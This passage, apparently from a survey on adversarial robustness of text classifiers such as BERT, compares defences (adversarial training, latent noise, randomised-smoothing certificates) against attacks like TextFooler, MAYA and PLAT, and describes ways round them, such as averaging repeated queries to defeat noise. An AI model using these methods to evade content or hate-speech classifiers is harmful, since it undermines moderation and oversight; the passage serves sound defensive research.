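All these methods assume that the developer knows which edits the attacker can make. Ivgi and Berant altered texts by replacing words with synonyms from a dictionary, and they limited the share of words replaced. Common limits are 10% and 20%, which would allow four or eight scattered substitutions in a 40-word text, but no added words or rewritten phrases. They measured robustness with the same kind of edit, so their results don't show how the classifiers would handle a span edit.

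SP-Defence, which Xu and colleagues published with SP-Attack in 2025, alters at most one word per training text. For half of each batch, it uses the gradient to estimate which replacement would most lower the correct class's probability, and makes that replacement. The other half is a random mix of unaltered texts, texts with one random replacement, and texts with one word that is much more common in another class. The table shows how often SP-Attack then flipped BERT's predictions. A2T is an older training method that uses a fast gradient-based attack.

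| Dataset | No defence | A2T | SP-Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 82.7% | 62.7% | 33.7% |
| MR | 93.5% | 69.3% | 61.8% |
| SST-2 | 82.1% | 69.5% | 68.8% |
| Hate speech | 92.1% | 87.3% | 64.4% |

SP-Defence lowered BERT's accuracy on unaltered texts by at most 1.3 percentage points, but much of the improvement in robustness did not carry over to new texts. On MR, the estimated robustness to single-word changes, ρ, rose from 86.4% to 99.8% on training texts but only from 77.2% to 83.1% on test texts.

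The training also helped against attacks that can change several words. Xu and colleagues ran TextFooler, BAE and CLARE against BERT and DistilBERT on all four datasets, and the success rate fell in 20 of 24 comparisons. One likely reason is that a multi-word attack builds on the effect of each edit, so the attacker needs more edits when the classifier reacts less to single changes. CLARE can insert and merge words, so the test included some edits that change a text's length, but not rewritten phrases.

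### Training with shifted word vectors

Searching for harmful words during training is slow. A faster method shifts the token vectors directly, which a developer can do with gradients. The training objective, averaged over all training texts, is

min_θ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(f(x + δ; θ), y).

θ stands for the classifier's parameters, L is its loss, and δ is a shift of the text's token vectors, no larger than ε. At each step, the developer looks for the shift that raises the loss most, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the shifted vectors.

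This method needs no synonym list, but it assumes that an attacker's edits resemble small shifts of the existing vectors. Replacing a word with a close synonym may fit that assumption, but inserting a word does not, because it adds a vector and moves every later word to a new position, whereas x + δ always has as many vectors as x.

Lei and colleagues tested this kind of defence by running PLAT and three other attacks on a BERT model trained on Yelp with TAVAT, a 2021 method designed to resist word-level attacks. The table compares the results with those for their ordinary BERT model.

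| Attack | Success, ordinary | Success, TAVAT | Edit distance, ordinary | Edit distance, TAVAT | Perplexity, ordinary | Perplexity, TAVAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 94.5% | 64.2% | 0.11 | 0.23 | 101.1 | 185.5 |
| CLARE | 97.3% | 92.5% | 0.07 | 0.12 | 65.2 | 76.1 |
| MAYA | 97.0% | 98.6% | 0.43 | 0.57 | 78.9 | 82.1 |
| PLAT | 98.4% | 99.2% | 0.17 | 0.28 | 56.8 | 55.7 |

TAVAT made every attack change more of the text. PLAT's edit distance rose from about 22 words to 36 in a 130-word review, but its texts stayed just as fluent and it still flipped nearly every prediction. TextFooler had to change twice as many words, its texts became much less fluent, and it failed on over a third of the reviews. The slightly higher success rates of MAYA and PLAT may only reflect differences between two separately trained models.

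PLAT's phrase rewriting may not be the reason it got past the defence. CLARE changes only one or two tokens at a time, yet its success rate fell by less than five points. PLAT also has far more candidates than TextFooler and no similarity check, which gives it a better chance of finding an edit that still works.

The success rates also don't measure how many of the altered reviews kept their sentiment. Lei and colleagues' volunteers judged only attacks on the ordinary model, and PLAT may preserve the label less often when it has to change 36 words instead of 22.

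### Adding paraphrased phrases to the training data

A developer can also train on the kind of edit that MAYA makes. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MPAT*, combine paraphrases, synonyms and shifted vectors:

1. Parse each training text and paraphrase its phrases one at a time.
2. Discard any result with a higher perplexity than the original.
3. Replace 35% of the words in each remaining text with random synonyms from WordNet.
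4. Pick one version at random, sometimes the original, and shift its token vectors to raise the loss.
5. Train the classifier to give this version the original label, with a penalty if its final internal vector is far from that of the original text.

MPAT greatly reduced the success rates of BERT-Attack, TextFooler and PWWS against BERT. On IMDB, BERT-Attack's success rate fell from 87.4% to 24.5% and TextFooler's from 56.3% to 6.8%. But all three attacks replace single words, so the experiments don't show whether paraphrases in the training data protect against MAYA or PLAT.

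The paper's ablation suggests that paraphrases add little protection against single-word attacks. The table shows success rates against BERT, apparently for PWWS.

| Training | IMDB | AG News | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 44.6% | 33.9% | 29.2% |
| Paraphrases only | 40.3% | 19.9% | 17.1% |
| Synonyms only | 18.6% | 11.5% | 16.2% |
| Synonyms and shifted vectors | 18.2% | 10.2% | 11.9% |
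| All three | 17.0% | 12.9% | 10.2% |

Adding paraphrases to the other two methods lowered the attack's success rate by less than two points on IMDB and SNLI and raised it by almost three on AG News. Paraphrases alone barely helped on IMDB. A classifier trained on one kind of edit may therefore remain vulnerable to another. An attack that rewrites phrases would be a better test of what the paraphrases contribute.

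### Noise that misleads the attacker

Score-based attacks depend on small differences between the classifier's output scores. AdvFooler, the defence Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) present in *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations*, makes those differences unreliable by adding fresh random noise to the classifier's internal vectors every time it processes a text. It requires no retraining or assumptions about which words the attacker will use, but it relies on the attacker learning by querying the protected model.

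Let h(x) be the internal vector to which the defence adds noise with variance ν, and let g_y be the part of the model that turns this vector into the correct class's score. For small ν, an importance score I becomes a random number with mean I and variance

ν · (‖∇g_y(h(x))‖² + ‖∇g_y(h(x̃))‖²),

where x̃ is the text with a word or phrase removed. The published formula leaves out the squares, presumably by mistake. More noise makes the ranking less reliable, but too much also causes errors on ordinary texts. The developers therefore chose the noise level so that accuracy fell by no more than about one percentage point.

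In the invented review "A warm film with superb acting", "superb" had an importance score of 0.38, "warm" 0.15 and "acting" 0.05. If noise gives each returned probability a standard deviation of 0.10, the attacker ranks "warm" above "superb" only about 5% of the time, but "acting" above "warm" about 24% of the time. In one of Hoang and colleagues' examples from AG News, noise made "Yesterday" replace "Airlines" as the word ranked most important.

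MAYA also uses the victim model's probabilities to choose between paraphrases, so noise can distort its choices in the same way. Hoang and colleagues tested MAYA on AG News against BERT with AdvFooler and five other defences. The table compares MAYA's success rates with TextFooler's in their main experiment.

| Defence | Method | TextFooler | MAYA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 60.9% | 94.8% |
| FreeLB | Trains with shifted word vectors | 47.1% | 92.2% |
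| InfoBERT | Trains with extra terms from information theory | 49.6% | 89.9% |
| SAFER | Combines predictions for copies with random synonyms | 50.1% | 82.0% |
| RanMASK | Combines predictions for copies with random masks | 38.9% | 78.0% |
| AdvFooler | Adds noise to internal vectors | 45.9% | 77.5% |
| TMD | Moves a text's vector closer to those of normal texts | 44.8% | 70.2% |

FreeLB lowered TextFooler's success rate by 14 points but MAYA's by less than 3, which fits the TAVAT results on Yelp. AdvFooler lowered TextFooler's rate by 15 points and MAYA's by 17, and TMD was more effective against MAYA than against TextFooler. Defences that change how the model processes a text at the time of the attack therefore carried over better to MAYA than training on shifted vectors did. But AdvFooler raised MAYA's average number of queries only from 173 to 199, while it raised TextFooler's from 317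 to 701.

An attacker can submit the same text k times and average the answers, which divides the variance of the noise by k. Under TextFooler's usual query limit, this weakened the attack because it ran out of queries, and BERT's accuracy under attack on AG News rose from 50.1% to 70.2%. With ten times as many queries, accuracy fell to 41.0%, close to the unprotected model's 36.8%. On IMDB, the same increase still left accuracy at 41.2%, compared with 11.9% without the defence. Hoang and colleagues did not test repeated queries with MAYA.

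Noise also reduced the success rate of a label-only attack from 38.1% to 15.4% or less, depending on the noise level. Such an attack usually ends with a text just across the boundary between classes, so a little noise can restore the correct prediction.

The defence should be less effective against an attacker who searches on substitute models, because the noise affects only the final submission. An experiment with HotFlip, the white-box attack, supports this. On AG News, HotFlip flipped 60.0% of the ordinary model's predictions and 34.2% of the noisy model's when it attacked each directly. When it searched on the ordinary model and then submitted the finished texts to the noisy one, it flipped 48.5% of the noisy model's predictions.

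### What a certificate guarantees

The results above apply only to the attacks researchers tried, and a better search might succeed. A certificate, by contrast, is a proof that no edit of a stated kind can change the prediction for a particular text. Interval bound propagation, for example, encloses the vectors of a word's listed synonyms in a box and calculates how far the classifier's scores could move for any point inside it. If the correct class still scores highest in the worst case, no combination of listed synonyms can change the prediction. However, this method works only on fairly small models.

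Randomised smoothing works with BERT because it needs only the model's predictions. The defender makes many randomly altered copies of a text, classifies them all and returns the most common class. RanMASK alters the copies by masking words. Suppose it masks 90% of the words in each copy and an attacker has replaced three words. All three are masked in about 73% (0.9³) of the copies, which are therefore the same as they would have been without the attack. The edits can change the predictions for at most the other 27% or so. If the correct class had more than 77% of the predictions before the attack, it keeps its majority.

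This proof compares the two texts position by position, so it doesn't work when an edit changes the text's length. If an attacker inserts one word near the start of a 43-word news item, about 40 words move to new positions, and all of them count as changed. The masks would cover all 40 in only about 1.5% of copies, far too few for a guarantee.

A certificate based on a synonym list has a similar limit. If the list has four synonyms for "warm" and three for "superb", the certificate for the six-word review covers 5 · 4 − 1 = 19 altered texts, all six words long. It does not cover "A warm film with truly superb acting" or any version in which a new phrase replaces "superb acting", though the classifier might still get these right. SAFER's certificate, for example, covers only word substitutions, and MAYA flipped 82.0% of SAFER's predictions.

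Voting also slows classification and can reduce accuracy. Classifying the IMDB test set took 75 seconds with ordinary BERT and about 1,750 seconds with RanMASK or SAFER. On AG News, masking 90% of the words reduced RanMASK's accuracy to 90.1%. Masking only 30% brought it back to 93.5%, but TextFooler's success rate then rose to 74.1%, higher than against the unprotected model.

### Certificates for insertions and deletions

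Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Text-CRS*, extend certificates from synonym substitution to reordering, insertion and deletion. They treat a text as a fixed number of word vectors in a certain order, with padding at the end of short texts. An edit can then change the vectors, their order or both, and the method uses a different kind of random noise for each operation:

| Operation | Noise used for the certificate |
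|---|---|
| Synonym substitution | Random synonyms, with closer ones more likely |
| Reordering | Random changes of word order |
| Insertion | Gaussian noise added to the word vectors |
| Deletion | Randomly setting some word vectors to zero |

The noisy copies vote, and the margin of the vote determines how large an edit the certificate covers. In the standard form of randomised smoothing with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the prediction stays the same for any shift smaller than

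R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)],

where p_A and p_B are the vote shares of the two leading classes and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With shares of 95% and 5%, R is about 1.64σ. If the vote is closer, at 60% to 40%, R is only about 0.25σ.

Text-CRS reached an average certified accuracy of 81.7% in tests with BERT and a recurrent network on AG News, Amazon and IMDB. Certified accuracy is the share of texts that a classifier labels correctly and is guaranteed to keep labelling correctly after edits up to a given size. The guarantee doesn't cover larger insertions or deletions.

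A span edit combines deletions, insertions and substitutions, and Zhang and colleagues allow the attacker to combine these operations. A certificate of this kind could therefore cover a merge or a short new phrase if the total change stays within its limit. It is much less likely to cover the average PLAT or MAYA attack on AG News, which changed a third or more of the text. Paraphrasing whole sentences is also outside Zhang and colleagues' main focus.
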